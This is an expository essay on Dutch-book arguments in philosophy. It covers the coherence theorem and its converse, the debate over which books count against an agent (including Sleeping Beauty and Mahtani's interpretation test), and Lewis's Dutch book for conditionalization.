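# Dutch-book arguments, the question of which books count, and their use in logical induction

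## Betting prices and the basic Dutch-book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that a person accepts one by one, each at a price that looks fair to her, but that together lose her money however things turn out. Philosophers use Dutch books to argue about what makes beliefs rational. The best-known argument concludes that degrees of belief should obey the laws of probability, and related arguments concern how beliefs should change over time. Frank Ramsey mentioned the idea almost in passing in his essay "Truth and Probability" (1926), and the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti published the first proof of the theorem behind it.

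A loss by itself proves little, since a person can also lose to a bookie who knows more than she does. Much of the literature is therefore about which Dutch books count against the loser. In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and co-authors built one answer into logical induction, a theory of how to reason well without knowing all of logic.

The origin of the name "Dutch book" is unsettled. Hájek (2008), in *Dutch Book Arguments*, mentions seventeenth-century Dutch merchants' reputation for canniness but calls that etymology speculative. The name was in print by 1955, when R. Sherman Lehman credited it to bookmakers. In the philosophical literature, the agent posts her prices and the bookie chooses which bets to make with her at those prices, whereas at a racetrack the bookie posts the odds and the public picks the bets.

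### Credences as fair prices

A credence is a degree of belief in a claim, from 0 (certainty that it is false) to 1 (certainty that it is true). To measure one, Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* starts from a ticket that pays one unit of money if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. Suppose an agent has credence 0.8 that it will rain tomorrow. Her average payoff from a $1 ticket on rain, weighted by her credences, is 0.8 × $1 + 0.2 × $0, or 80 cents. She should buy the ticket at any lower price and sell one at any higher price, where selling means taking the money now and paying out $1 if it rains. Eighty cents is her fair price, at which she is willing to either buy or sell.

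Dutch-book arguments reverse this and infer the credence from the price. De Finetti even identified the two. Schwarz compares the inference to weighing a lump of iron. No number is written inside the iron, but we can assign it one using a balance and a standard kilogram. In betting, the $1 ticket serves as the standard kilogram.

Selling a ticket on a claim has the same effect as buying one on its negation. If the agent sells the rain ticket for 80 cents, she loses 20 cents if it rains and gains 80 cents if it stays dry. She would lose or gain the same amounts by buying a ticket on "no rain" for 20 cents.

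### What the axioms ask, and what breaking them costs

Credences are coherent when they obey the three probability axioms. No credence may be below 0. Every tautology, such as "it will rain or it will not", must have credence 1. This requirement is hard to meet for anyone who cannot recognise every tautology. When two claims cannot both be true, the credence in "one or the other" must equal the sum of the credences in the two.

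Susan Vineberg's *Dutch Book Arguments*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows how to construct a book for each way of breaking the axioms. If an agent prices a ticket at minus 20 cents, she will sell it at that price, which means she pays the bookie 20 cents to take it and owes him another dollar if the claim turns out true. If she prices a ticket on a tautology at 90 cents, the bookie buys it from her at that price and collects a dollar.

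To illustrate the rule for adding credences, Schwarz supposes that an agent has credences of 0.4 in A, 0.2 in B and 0.5 in "A or B", where A and B exclude each other. The agent buys tickets on A and B for 60 cents in total and sells a ticket on "A or B" for 50 cents. Her two tickets pay a dollar in exactly the cases in which she owes a dollar on the one she sold, so the payouts cancel and she loses 10 cents whatever happens. If her credence in "A or B" were above 0.6, the bookie would instead sell her the ticket on "A or B" and buy the other two from her.

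A smaller Dutch book can be made with only two tickets, each paying $1 if its sentence is true. Suppose the agent has credence 0.6 in "all whales are mammals" and 0.5 in its negation. She buys both tickets for $1.10 in total, and exactly one of them pays, so she loses $0.10 either way.

| | Price of both tickets | Ticket on the claim pays | Ticket on the negation pays | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
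| All whales are mammals | $1.10 | $1 | $0 | −$0.10 |
| Some whale is not a mammal | $1.10 | $0 | $1 | −$0.10 |

Exactly one of the claim and its negation must be true, so the axioms require her credences in them to add up to 1. She would also lose money with credences of 0.4 and 0.5, because the bookie would buy both tickets from her for a total of 90 cents and collect $1.

The ten-cent loss is not meaningful by itself, because an agent with the same credences would lose $100 on thousand-dollar tickets. For this reason, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) treat a Dutch book as a yes-or-no test in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, a study of the probability judgments of language models. The size of the loss becomes informative once the stakes are capped. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) show that the largest profit a bookie can guarantee per dollar staked equals the distance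 from the stated probabilities to the nearest coherent ones. They measure this distance by the largest gap on any single claim. In the whale book, the agent loses 10 cents on $2 of stakes, or 5 cents per dollar, and the nearest coherent credences, 0.55 and 0.45, each differ from the agent's by 0.05.

### The theorem and its converse

In the general case the agent has prices p₁, …, pₙ on finitely many claims, and the bookie picks a stake bᵢ for each, positive if she is to buy and negative if she is to sell. Let vᵢ be 1 if claim i is true and 0 if it is false. Her net result is then

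b₁(v₁ − p₁) + … + bₙ(vₙ − pₙ),

and a Dutch book is a choice of stakes that makes this sum negative in every possibility. According to the Dutch book theorem, such a choice exists whenever the prices break the axioms; the recipes above are its proof. The converse theorem, which John Kemeny and Lehman proved independently in 1955, is that no such choice exists when the prices obey them.

Schwarz outlines a short proof of the converse. Coherent credences spread a total weight of 1 over the possibilities, with no negative weights, and the fair price of a ticket is the total weight on the possibilities in which it pays. Any single bet at a fair price therefore has an average result of zero. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a finite set of such bets also has an average of zero. The set therefore cannot lose in every possibility, because its average would then be negative. Prices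 better than fair only raise the average.

The argument for coherence needs this converse as much as it needs the theorem. If coherent people were also open to Dutch books, avoiding them would be no reason to be coherent. Hájek compares this to warning that people who break some rule will eventually die. The warning is true, but it gives nobody a reason to keep the rule, because people who keep it die too. Ramsey seems to have known that coherence protects against a Dutch book, though there is no record that he proved it.

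### From the theorems to a rule for belief

Both theorems are about prices, and neither mentions rationality. The step to a rule for belief takes some philosophy:

1. An agent's credences fix the prices at which she finds bets acceptable.
2. If she finds each of several bets acceptable, she finds them acceptable together.
3. To find a sure loss acceptable reveals a defect in her.

Together with the two theorems, these premises imply that incoherent credences involve a defect that coherent ones do not. Critics have challenged each premise.

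A person's credence in a claim can easily differ from the price they would sensibly pay for a bet on it. Someone who is a dollar short of the bus fare home may sensibly gamble for it at poor odds. Schwarz is confident that he will buy no bets today, yet he would be foolish to pay even 10 cents for a ticket on that claim, since buying the ticket makes it false. A common fix is to set the stakes in units of utility, which measure how much the agent values an outcome. But Hájek points out that these units are usually defined using a theorem of Ramsey's, which derives utilities and probabilities together from well-ordered preferences. Anyone who accepts that theorem already has an argument for coherence and does not need the Dutch-book argument.

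The calculation of the fair price also has a subtler problem. The rain example gave "no rain" a credence of 0.2 by subtracting rain's 0.8 from 1, and every step from a credence to a fair price uses the same subtraction. Vineberg credits Hedden (2013) with observing that the premise therefore assumes that the credences in a claim and its negation add up to 1, which is a good part of the conclusion. The whale agent's credences do not add up to 1. Her ticket on "all whales are mammals" costs 60 cents, so she stands to gain 40 cents or lose 60. If she weights the gain by 0.6 and the loss by the 0.5 she gives the negation, the purchase is worth minus 6 cents to her, and she has a reason to refuse it.

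The package principle is the assumption that bets that are acceptable individually remain acceptable in combination. Vineberg describes a traveller who has $4 and needs $2 for the bus, so she would take either of two $2 bets but not both. In Hájek's example, a man is confident that Labour will win the election and that his wife is in a good mood. She hates his betting on politics, so betting on Labour lowers the value of a bet on her good mood. Hájek adds that limiting the argument to bets that do not interfere with one another does not help, because an agent's only incoherent credences might concern the very claims for which the interference arises. Schwarz answers part of this objection by arguing that consistency requirements should not depend on subject matter, so if credences must be coherent about claims that betting leaves undisturbed, they must be coherent about everything. That seems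 right for cases like the wife's mood, but it does not help with the traveller, whose problem is a shortage of money.

The package principle seems to fail for infinite sets of bets. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) imagine Eve with an apple cut into infinitely many pieces. She is better off taking each piece, whichever others she takes, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many. Kemeny and Lehman considered only finite sets of bets, as does the basic argument.

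### Exposure to loss, and the sure gain on the other side

On a practical reading, the defect is that the agent exposes herself to losing money. But she may never meet a bookie who would exploit this, and she can decline to bet if she does. Vineberg considers situations in which the agent must post prices and an opponent out for profit chooses the sides and the stakes. Coherent prices are prudent there if the agent cares only about money, but few believers are in that position. Prudence may also be the wrong kind of reason. David Christensen, a critic of the practical reading, imagined a Bayesian Thought Police that tortures people with incoherent credences. Incoherence would then be very unwise, but the threat of torture would not show whether it is a fault in a belief.

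Hájek has also objected that a parallel "Czech book argument", with premises that look just as good, supports the conclusion that people ought to be incoherent. If the agent in the whale example sells both tickets at her own prices instead of buying them, she takes in $1.10, pays out $1, and gains 10 cents whatever happens. Reversing the bets turns any Dutch book into a sure gain in this way, while a coherent agent who trades only at her fair prices can have neither a sure loss nor a sure gain.

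He replies, as Vineberg also reports, by restating the theorems for bets that are "fair or favourable". An agent who will pay 80 cents for a ticket will certainly pay 70, and the original wording left such bets out. The argument against incoherence still works after this change. The incoherent agent still faces a Dutch book, since fair bets are among the fair or favourable ones, and the coherent agent is still safe, since bets with averages of zero or more cannot add up to a loss in every possibility. The Czech argument fails, however, because its converse is now false. Suppose a coherent agent prices rain at 80 cents and "no rain" at 20, and somebody offers her the two tickets at 70 and 10. She buys both for a total of 80 cents and is certain to receive a dollar. Sure gains are thus available to both coherent and incoherent agents, while only incoherent agents are exposed to sure losses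 at prices they accept.

This restores the asymmetry, but the practical reading still fails. An incoherent agent may still happen to meet a bookie who takes the losing side, so the possibility of a loss does not show that she is irrational.

### Inconsistent valuation

Ramsey's own remarks point to a different defect. He wrote that if someone's credences broke the laws of probability, her choice would depend on "the precise form in which the options were offered", which would be absurd. Brian Skyrms and Brad Armendt developed this into a reading on which the bookie only illustrates a fault the agent already has. In the whale example, the two tickets together pay exactly $1 in every possibility, yet the agent values them at $1.10 and a one-dollar banknote at $1. Armendt calls this "divided-mind inconsistency". The agent has it even if she refuses to bet or the bookie is generous.

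The reading still depends on the package principle, because an agent who declines to add up the prices of her tickets has not put a price on the pair. It also fits some violations of the axioms better than others. Vineberg points out that a person could be incoherent by being slightly unsure of one logical truth, and it is hard to find two conflicting valuations in that case.

Christensen worries that the argument places the fault in an agent's preferences rather than her beliefs. He doubts that being more confident in P than in "P or Q" is at bottom a fault in preferences. His own version of the argument concerns "simple agents", who value only money and value each additional dollar equally. If such an agent has incoherent beliefs, they sanction as fair a set of bets that is guaranteed to lose money. Christensen concludes that these beliefs are defective, and that they must therefore be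 defective in anyone who holds them. Vineberg objects that the example shows the beliefs to be defective only in combination with the simple agent's preferences, and that they might be harmless in combination with others.

Schwarz answers that objection by giving the incoherent agent an imaginary counterpart who has the same beliefs, wants only money and always chooses the option with the highest expected value. The counterpart accepts a sure loss, which is irrational for someone with her aims. Her desires are odd but consistent and her way of choosing is correct, so the fault must be in her beliefs, which she shares with the original agent. The argument explicitly assumes that what a person wants makes no difference to whether her beliefs are rational. I find that assumption hard to reject on its own, but Hedden's point applies here too. An agent whose credences in a claim and its negation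 do not add up to 1 has more than one way to calculate an expected value, and the argument works only if the counterpart uses the one that leads to the loss.

Vineberg argues only for a conditional claim, that if we assume an idealised link between an agent's credences and how she values bets, incoherence is a defect in how she evaluates her options. The defect is internal to her, because the bookie can construct the whole book from her credences without knowing anything about the subject of the bets.

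## Which Dutch books count against an agent

Suppose someone shuffles a deck, draws a card and lays it face down. The agent prices a ticket on "the card is red" at 50 cents. The bookie has peeked and seen that the card is black, so he sells her the ticket and keeps the 50 cents. He was certain to win because he had seen the card and she had not, but there is nothing wrong with her credences.

By contrast, the bookie in the whale example needs to know nothing about whales. The difference suggests a no-advantage condition: a Dutch book counts against an agent only if the bookie did not win through knowledge that she lacked. A Dutch book that shows a fault in the agent, and not merely better information in the bookie, is a valid book. To apply the condition, one has to settle three things:

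- what the bookie may know;
- over which possibilities the loss must be sure;
- whether the bookie may risk any money of his own.

### Knowledge, possibilities and risk

A bookie who places all his bets at once can be certain of a profit only if the agent loses in every possibility that the bookie's knowledge leaves open. The more the bookie knows, the fewer possibilities remain and the easier it is to find a book.

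A bookie who can let his choice of bets depend on the facts can guarantee that an agent loses money even if her prices are coherent. Suppose he follows the strategy "sell her a ticket on red if the card is black, and a ticket on black if it is red". An agent who coherently prices both tickets at 50 cents loses 50 cents whether the card is red or black. The strategy is unfair because only someone who has seen the card can follow it. Mahtani (2015) makes the same point in *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* with a coin that has landed out of sight. A bookie who does not know how it landed cannot follow the rule "offer a bet on heads if and only if the coin landed tails".

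A bookie who knew the agent's future prices would also have an unfair advantage. In another of Mahtani's examples, an agent starts the morning with credence 1/2 that the cricket will be cancelled. By lunchtime storm clouds have gathered, and her credence is 3/4. A bookie who knew in the morning that her price would rise could buy a ticket from her for 50 cents and sell it back to her at lunchtime for 75, making a sure 25 cents. He could do this to anyone who ever changes her mind. Mahtani therefore lets the bookie see only the agent's current prices. The Dutch book argument for updating by conditional probability needs a bookie who also knows how the agent would respond to what she might learn.

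Traditionally, the bookie may not risk any money. If a winning gamble counted as a Dutch book, the agent would be at fault whenever the bookie got lucky. A bookie who guessed that the card was black would win the same 50 cents as one who had peeked. A single round cannot show whether the bookie was lucky or the agent's prices were faulty, but a long run of betting can. Logical induction therefore allows bookies to risk a limited sum, and counts their winnings against the agent only if those winnings grow without limit.

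### What the agent believed and what she could have known

The no-advantage condition compares the bookie's knowledge with the agent's. The agent's knowledge can be defined as either only what she actually believed when she set her prices or everything she could have known. The second definition lets the bookie use more information, so it makes more books valid.

Suppose an agent has not added 17 and 25, and prices a ticket on "17 + 25 = 42" at 60 cents. A bookie who has done the sum buys the ticket from her at that price and collects a dollar. Under a standard that lets the bookie use only what the agent believed, he may not use the sum, so the book is not valid. This standard is never unfair to the agent, because the bookie can win only by combining beliefs she already had. *Thoughts on Logical Dutch Book Arguments*, a forum post, applies a similar standard to mathematics, where the bookie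 works from the agent's current "logical knowledge", meaning the results of the computations it has run so far.

But the less an agent has thought about, the harder it is to fault her by this standard. It excuses an agent who could have done the sum in a few seconds but didn't think to. Strictly applied, it even excuses the whale agent, provided it never occurred to her that exactly one of her two tickets would pay.

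If the bookie may use whatever the agent could have known, an agent who skipped a calculation is at fault. But it is hard to say what the agent could have known. Someone who has measured the two short sides of a right triangle can work out the third, which takes a moment with small whole numbers and much longer by hand with twenty-digit numbers. The prime factors of a 600-digit number also follow from the number itself, but finding them may be beyond any computer. In each case, a bookie who has the answer knows only what already followed from what the agent had seen. The standard can't be applied without specifying how much time and which methods the agent had, and this has led to the charge that it is circular.

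### A bookie who sees only the prices

In the usual Dutch-book argument, the bookie knows only the agent's prices. Mahtani pictures him with a "credence spreadsheet" that lists claims in one column and the agent's credence in each claim in the next. This seems fair, since whether credences are coherent should depend only on the credences. The bookie holds them fixed and looks for bets that the agent would lose however the rest of the world varied.

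Even this bookie can know more than the agent. In an example of Mahtani's, Charlotte has a credence of 0.75 that London is a capital city, but she is unsure of her own credence and is only 0.8 confident that it is 0.75. The bookie reads the 0.75 off the spreadsheet, buys a ticket from her for 80 cents that pays a dollar if her credence is 0.75, and collects the dollar. Charlotte loses money even though her credences obey the axioms. The converse theorem only rules out bets that lose her money in every possibility, including those in which her credence is not 0.75, and the bookie has already excluded those.

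Mahtani regards Charlotte as blameless, because a coherent person can be unsure of her blood group, or of whether she is in love, and so presumably of her credences too. Pust, in *Dutch Books and Logical Form* (2022), finds the comparison strained. A person can't discover her blood group by introspection, and her rationality is judged by her credences, not her blood group.

The two standards help to explain the disagreement. Charlotte was not certain that her credence was 0.75, so the bookie had an advantage by the standard of actual belief. Whether she could have known her credence depends on how precisely people can judge their own confidence. Few people could tell a credence of 0.75 from one of 0.74 by introspection. The book works against anyone who is less than certain of the exact figure, and requiring that certainty seems too demanding.

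### Sleeping Beauty and the sleeping bookie

The Sleeping Beauty problem is a test case in which the bookie's knowledge has to match the agent's very closely. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and on Tuesday, and a drug makes her forget the first waking. She knows all this in advance, but when she wakes she cannot tell which day it is. Halfers hold that her credence in heads when she wakes should be 1/2, because she has learned nothing relevant. Thirders hold that it should be 1/3, because if the researchers repeated the experiment many times, a third of the wakings would follow heads.

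Hitchcock's *Beauty and the Bets* (2004) gave a Dutch-book argument for 1/3. He required that the bookie know no more than Beauty does, so we can imagine the bookie taking the same drug and sleeping and waking when she does. If Beauty is a halfer, she considers even-money bets on the coin fair both on Sunday and on waking. On Sunday the bookie has her bet $15 on tails, and at each waking he has her bet $10 on heads.

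| | Sunday bet | Monday bet | Tuesday bet | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | −$15 | +$10 | none | −$5 |
| Tails | +$15 | −$10 | −$10 | −$5 |

A thirder would refuse the waking bet at even money, because she wants to win $20 on heads for every $10 she risks. The bookie cannot tell Monday from Tuesday either, so he must offer the same bet at both wakings. Bradley and Leitgeb, in *When Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart* (2006), show that he then has no Dutch book against her. If she bets y on tails on Sunday and x on heads at each waking, she nets 2x − y if the coin lands heads and y − 2x if it lands tails. The two results add up to zero, so they cannot both be losses.

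A bookie who knew the day could also guarantee a loss for the thirder. He could have her bet $15 on tails at even odds on Sunday, offer nothing on Monday, and on Tuesday let her risk $20 to win $40 on heads. If the coin landed heads, she would lose $15. If it landed tails, she would win $15 and then lose $20. The same method works against any Beauty with some credence in heads, because on Tuesday the bookie knows that the coin landed tails.

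Bradley and Leitgeb accept both the condition and the arithmetic, but deny that the book shows anything about Beauty's credence. They observe that the second waking bet is offered only when it will lose. In their parallel case, an agent is offered a bet on heads after a fair coin has landed. The money is real if the coin landed tails, but all of it has been replaced with perfect forgeries if the coin landed heads. Neither the agent nor the bookie can tell the difference. She should not bet on heads at any odds, since she can win only worthless paper, yet her credence in heads should stay at 1/2. If they are right, a book can meet the no-advantage condition without showing a fault in the agent's credences. Draper and Pust (2008), in *Diachronic Dutch books and sleeping beauty*, call the criticism unconvincing, though they have their own worries about Hitchcock's book and construct a different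 one for 1/3.

Whether Beauty accepts the waking bet also depends on her decision theory, as *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (Zhang, 2026) explains using results by Rachael Briggs. If she follows causal decision theory, she treats her choice at the other waking as independent of her current one, whereas if she follows evidential decision theory, she expects to choose the same way both times. For an evidential halfer, Hitchcock's waking bet therefore gains $10 on heads and loses $20 on tails. Its expected value to her is −$5, so she refuses it.

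However, Briggs constructed a Dutch book against the evidential thirder. On Sunday she accepts a bet that wins $15 on heads and loses $15 on tails, and at each waking she accepts one that loses $20 on heads and wins $5 on tails. Because she counts the $5 twice, she values the waking bet at 1/3 × (−$20) + 2/3 × $10 = $0 and considers it fair. She loses $5 whether the coin lands heads or tails. In both this book and Hitchcock's, the bookie knows no more than Beauty, so the no-advantage condition does not settle whether her credence in heads should be 1/2 or 1/3. Zhang chooses 1/2 on other grounds, arguing that causal decision theory does not suit the problem because on Monday Beauty has not yet made her Tuesday choice.

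In *Sleeping Kelly*, Abramowitz (2025) imposes a strict version of Hitchcock's demand. The experimenter must fix the waking bet before the experiment begins, offer the same bet at every waking and never use information that Beauty lacks. Each bet multiplies Beauty's wealth by a factor that depends on the outcome, and she accepts it only if it would make her wealth grow in the long run. To test this, she raises each outcome's factor to the power of that outcome's probability, multiplies the results and checks that the product is greater than 1.

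Suppose the Sunday bet multiplies her wealth by *a* on heads and *b* on tails, and each waking bet multiplies it by *c* on heads and *d* on tails. She accepts the Sunday bet if *ab* > 1. A thirder accepts the waking bet if *cd*² > 1, since she thinks tails is twice as likely as heads. To lose either way, she would need *ac* < 1 and *bd*² < 1, which together imply *abcd*² < 1. But if she accepted both bets, *abcd*² > 1, so she can't lose either way. A halfer accepts the waking bet if *cd* > 1, which makes a Dutch book possible. For example, if *a* is 0.66, *b* is 2, *c* is 1.5 and *d* is 0.67, she accepts every bet and ends with 99% of her money on heads and about 90% on tails.

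The result is a problem only for halfers who judge each waking bet on its own. Abramowitz also calculates Beauty's best strategy from the Sunday point of view, where her credence in heads is 1/2 and she counts both of the wakings that follow tails, and it is the same as the thirder's. A halfer who does this calculation on waking will therefore refuse the losing bet, as the evidential halfer does.

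### Two names for one planet

Other cases depend on which possibilities count. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus. An agent who does not know this prices "Hesperus is bright" at 70 cents and "Phosphorus is bright" at 50. A bookie who does know it sells her a ticket on the first sentence and buys a ticket on the second from her. Both tickets pay or neither does, so she loses 20 cents whatever happens.

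Many philosophers hold that there is no possible world in which Hesperus and Phosphorus are different things, because Venus could not have failed to be Venus. If only those possible worlds count, the agent is sure to lose. But she could not have discovered by thought alone that the two are identical. Astronomers had to observe it, and the bookie profits from their observations just as the other bookie profits from having peeked at the card. The agent could have looked through a telescope, but she could also have peeked at the card, so this does not distinguish the two cases. A fair test has to include the possibilities that she cannot rule out by thought alone. In one of these, the names belong to two planets, only Hesperus is bright, and she wins 80 cents.

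She has no such excuse if she is already confident that the names refer to the same planet. Suppose she prices "Hesperus is Phosphorus" at 90 cents, and the bookie sells her that ticket as well. She has paid $1.60 and received 50 cents. If the names refer to the same planet, the identity ticket pays a dollar and the other two cancel. If they don't, the identity ticket pays nothing and she can gain at most a dollar from the others. She loses at least 10 cents either way, and the bookie doesn't need to know which case is true. Her prices for the two brightness tickets are coherent only if they differ by no more than her credence that the names refer to different things.

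### Bets that lose under every interpretation

Mahtani proposes a test that gives the same verdicts by varying what the words mean. The idea comes from logic, where an interpretation assigns a meaning to every word except logical ones such as "all" and "not". A set of claims is consistent if some interpretation makes them all true. Someone who believes that all pencils are fish is deluded but consistent, because under some interpretation that sentence means that all cats are mammals. If he also believes that some pencil is not a fish, he is inconsistent, because no interpretation makes both sentences true. Mahtani extends this to credences by counting an agent as incoherent if and only if she would accept as fair a set of bets that loses her money under every interpretation of the claims involved.

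The bookie now sees the spreadsheet and may know any fact about the world, but he does not know what the non-logical words mean. Having seen the card does not help him, since for all he knows "red" means black. He can still make a Dutch book against the whale agent, because a sentence and its negation never both pay, whatever "whale" means. He cannot make one against the agent who has heard of Hesperus and Phosphorus but not that they are the same thing, since the names might refer to different things. He can make one if she also prices the identity at 90 cents, provided that the "is" of identity counts as a logical word.

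The Dutch book against Charlotte does not count against her either. Mahtani reinterprets "credence" as "half-credence", meaning half of a person's credence. Charlotte's half-credence that London is a capital city is 0.375, so the reinterpreted claim about her is false, and she keeps the 80 cents the bookie paid her. The same reinterpretation blocks the Dutch book for Reflection, the principle that an agent should defer to her own future credences. Mahtani counts this as an advantage of the test.

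Mahtani acknowledges that the original version of the test can count a Dutch book against a coherent agent. "There are at least two things" contains only logical words, so its meaning is the same under every interpretation. If an agent prices it at 60 cents, a bookie who knows that the world contains two things can buy the ticket and be sure of a profit. Yet a person who doubts the sentence could be coherent, though massively deluded. Mahtani therefore denies the bookie any knowledge that would rule out a logically possible world, and accepts that this leaves logical possibility unexplained.

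Briggs had earlier proposed that the bets must lose in every possible world, including worlds in which the agent has other credences and would have refused them. This condition also clears Charlotte of incoherence, since the bookie loses money on his bet in worlds where her credence is not 0.75. In the ordinary sense of "possible world", however, the bets on Hesperus and Phosphorus lose in every possible world, so the agent who knows no astronomy would be incoherent. This shows an advantage of varying the interpretation, though it does not refute Briggs, who was using a more technical sense of the term.

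Mahtani's test has more trouble with arithmetic. In ordinary predicate logic, "all", "some" and "not" are logical words, but "17" and "+" are not. The bookie therefore cannot use the sum of 17 and 25, and an agent who never added them counts as coherent. But an agent who fails to recognise a tautology ten thousand clauses long counts as incoherent, even if nobody could have checked it in a lifetime. The test depends on which words a claim contains, which has little to do with how hard the claim is to check.

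### The reply from logical form

Pust objects that rationality requires more than logical form can reveal. He lists eight truths of which a rational agent should plausibly be certain, including "if S knows that P, then P", "I exist" and "nothing is red and green all over". None is a truth of ordinary predicate logic. He also lists the transitivity of "taller than", by which Ann is taller than Carl if Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl. Suppose an agent prices a ticket on "Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Carl" at 40 cents and one on "Ann is taller than Carl" at 20. A bookie who sells her the first ticket and buys the second makes at least 20 cents. But the bookie cannot know this without a dictionary, since "is taller than" might mean "is a parent of". By Mahtani's test the agent is coherent, though she seems as muddled as the whale agent.

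Mahtani could respond by counting more words as logical. There are logics of necessity, knowledge, obligation and credence, and of words such as "I", "now" and "actually". Together these would cover six of Pust's eight truths, but not the other two, about colour and height. Demanding certainty about every necessary truth would be no better, since these include "Cicero is Tully" and "water is H₂O". Like "Hesperus is Phosphorus", these can't be learned by reasoning alone.

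A broader logic would also bring back the book against Charlotte. If "my", "now" and "credence" are logical words, the bookie can read most of the claim "my current credence that London is a capital city is 0.75". He does not know what the part about London means, but he can see the same symbols elsewhere in the spreadsheet with 0.75 beside them, so he knows that the claim is true and can buy the ticket for 80 cents. Mahtani could admit the logics of knowledge and obligation and exclude the logic of credence, but Pust sees no principled reason to treat them differently. The same objection applies to Mahtani's treatment of Reflection, which also depends on reinterpreting "credence".

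The objection from height and colour seems the stronger of the two, because it does not depend on which logics one accepts. It leads Pust to a different account, on which a Dutch book reveals a failure of rationality that one could detect without empirical information about the world outside the agent's credences. This is a form of the could-have-known standard on which the bookie may reason but may not gather further evidence. On this account, the agents who had not seen the card or studied astronomy are not at fault, but the agent who misjudged the heights and the agent who never added 17 and 25 are. Taken literally, however, the account implies that someone who has not factored a 600-digit number is also at fault, since reasoning alone would reveal the factors.

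## The Dutch book for updating by conditional probability

An agent whose prices obey the probability axioms today and tomorrow is safe from a Dutch book on each day, however much the prices change overnight. Ian Hacking made this point in 1967, as Howson (1993) recounts in *Dutch Book Arguments and Consistency*. It seemed to imply that Dutch-book arguments could not constrain changes of belief.

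The standard rule for changing beliefs is conditionalization. When an agent learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. This conditional credence is her old credence in "H and E" divided by her old credence in E. In 1972 David Lewis wrote a course handout containing a Dutch book against anyone who plans to follow a different rule. He thought the argument was well known, but he could not find it in print and had to reconstruct it. Paul Teller published it in 1973 with Lewis's permission, and the handout itself appeared much later as *Why conditionalize?*

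### The three trades

Suppose an agent is about to hear a weather forecast, which will predict either rain or a dry day for tomorrow. Let E be the claim that the forecast predicts rain, and H the claim that it will rain tomorrow. Her credence in E is 0.5 and her credence in "H and E" is 0.3, so her credence in H given E is 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. But she plans to adopt a credence of only 0.4 in H if the forecast predicts rain, and the bookie knows this.

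The book uses a conditional ticket, which pays $1 if H and E are both true, pays nothing if E is true and H is false, and refunds its price if E is false. The agent's fair price for it is 60 cents, because it pays the same as two ordinary tickets together. One pays $1 if "H and E" is true and costs 30 cents. The other pays 60 cents if E is false and costs 30 cents. In general, a conditional ticket with refund x is worth P(H and E) + x(1 − P(E)), where P is the agent's credence. This equals x only if x is P(H and E)/P(E), so the fair price of the conditional ticket is the agent's conditional credence in H given E.

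The bookie makes the following trades:

1. Before the forecast, he sells her the conditional ticket on rain for 60 cents.
2. At the same time, he sells her a ticket for 10 cents that pays 20 cents if the forecast predicts rain.
3. If the forecast predicts rain, he buys a $1 ticket on rain from her for 40 cents, which is now her fair price.

| | Conditional ticket | Ticket on the forecast | Ticket sold back | Net result |
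|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast of rain, and it rains | +$0.40 | +$0.10 | −$0.60 | −$0.10 |
| Forecast of rain, but it stays dry | −$0.60 | +$0.10 | +$0.40 | −$0.10 |
| Forecast of a dry day | $0 | −$0.10 | none | −$0.10 |

If the forecast predicts rain, the agent has bought a ticket on rain for 60 cents and sold one for 40. The payouts cancel, so she loses 20 cents on the pair but makes a net 10 cents on the forecast ticket. If it predicts a dry day, she gets a refund on the conditional ticket and loses the 10 cents she paid for the forecast ticket. Without the forecast ticket, the bookie would win 20 cents in the first case and nothing in the second.

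In general, let p be her credence in H given E, r the credence in H she plans to adopt on learning E, q her credence in E, and d the difference between p and r. If r is below p, the bookie sells her the conditional ticket for p. He also charges her qd for a ticket that pays d if E is true. If E is true, he then buys a ticket on H from her for r. She loses d on the two tickets on H and gains d − qd on the ticket on E, for a net loss of qd. If E is false, she loses the qd she paid for the ticket on E. If r is above p, the bookie instead buys the conditional ticket from her and, if E is true, sells her a ticket on H for r, and the rest is the same. Her guaranteed loss is the size of the deviation times her credence in E, which in the example is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10 cents per dollar ticket.

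### Why a conditionalizer is safe

As with the probability axioms, the argument needs a converse. Brian Skyrms proved in 1987 that no bookie can make a Dutch book against an agent whose credences are coherent and who plans to conditionalize. *A Mistake in Dynamic Coherence Arguments?* (Skyrms 1993) outlines the proof. Suppose the agent in the example plans to move to 0.6 after a forecast of rain. A bookie would then pay her 60 cents for a ticket on rain. He could get the same payoffs by buying the conditional ticket from her now, also for 60 cents. Every later bet is therefore equivalent to one she would accept today, and since today's prices are coherent, the bets cannot add up to a sure loss.

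The ratio that defines conditional credence is undefined when the agent's credence in the evidence is 0. This happens whenever she measures a continuous quantity such as temperature, since standard probability theory gives almost every exact value a probability of 0. In *A Dutch Book Theorem and Converse Dutch Book Theorem for Kolmogorov Conditionalization*, Rescorla uses Andrei Kolmogorov's theory of conditional probability for these cases. The theory sets the updated credences for all possible readings together. For any range of readings, the updated credences in H, weighted by the probabilities of the readings, must add up to the original credence that H is true and the reading falls in that range. Rescorla proves both a Dutch book theorem and its converse for this rule, assuming that probabilities add up over infinitely many mutually exclusive claims.

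### What the book assumes about the evidence and the plan

Lewis's book relies on three assumptions about the agent's situation:

- The agent and the bookie know what she might learn, and exactly one item on the list will turn out to be true.
- She becomes certain of what she learns, and it is true.
- The bookie knows what credence she will adopt in response.

If the possible pieces of evidence overlap, a bookie can guarantee a loss even for an agent who conditionalizes. Vineberg attributes this result to Gallow (2019). Suppose, for example, that a game show prize is behind one of three doors, and the agent gives each door a credence of 1/3. The host knows where the prize is and will open the left or the right door to show her that it is not there. She takes her possible evidence to be "the prize is not behind the left door" and "the prize is not behind the right door". Both are true if the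 prize is behind the middle door. Conditionalizing on either raises her credence in the middle door from 1/3 to 1/2. The bookie can buy a ticket from her for $2 that pays $6 if the prize is behind the middle door, then sell it back for $3 after the host has opened a door, so she loses $1 wherever the prize is.

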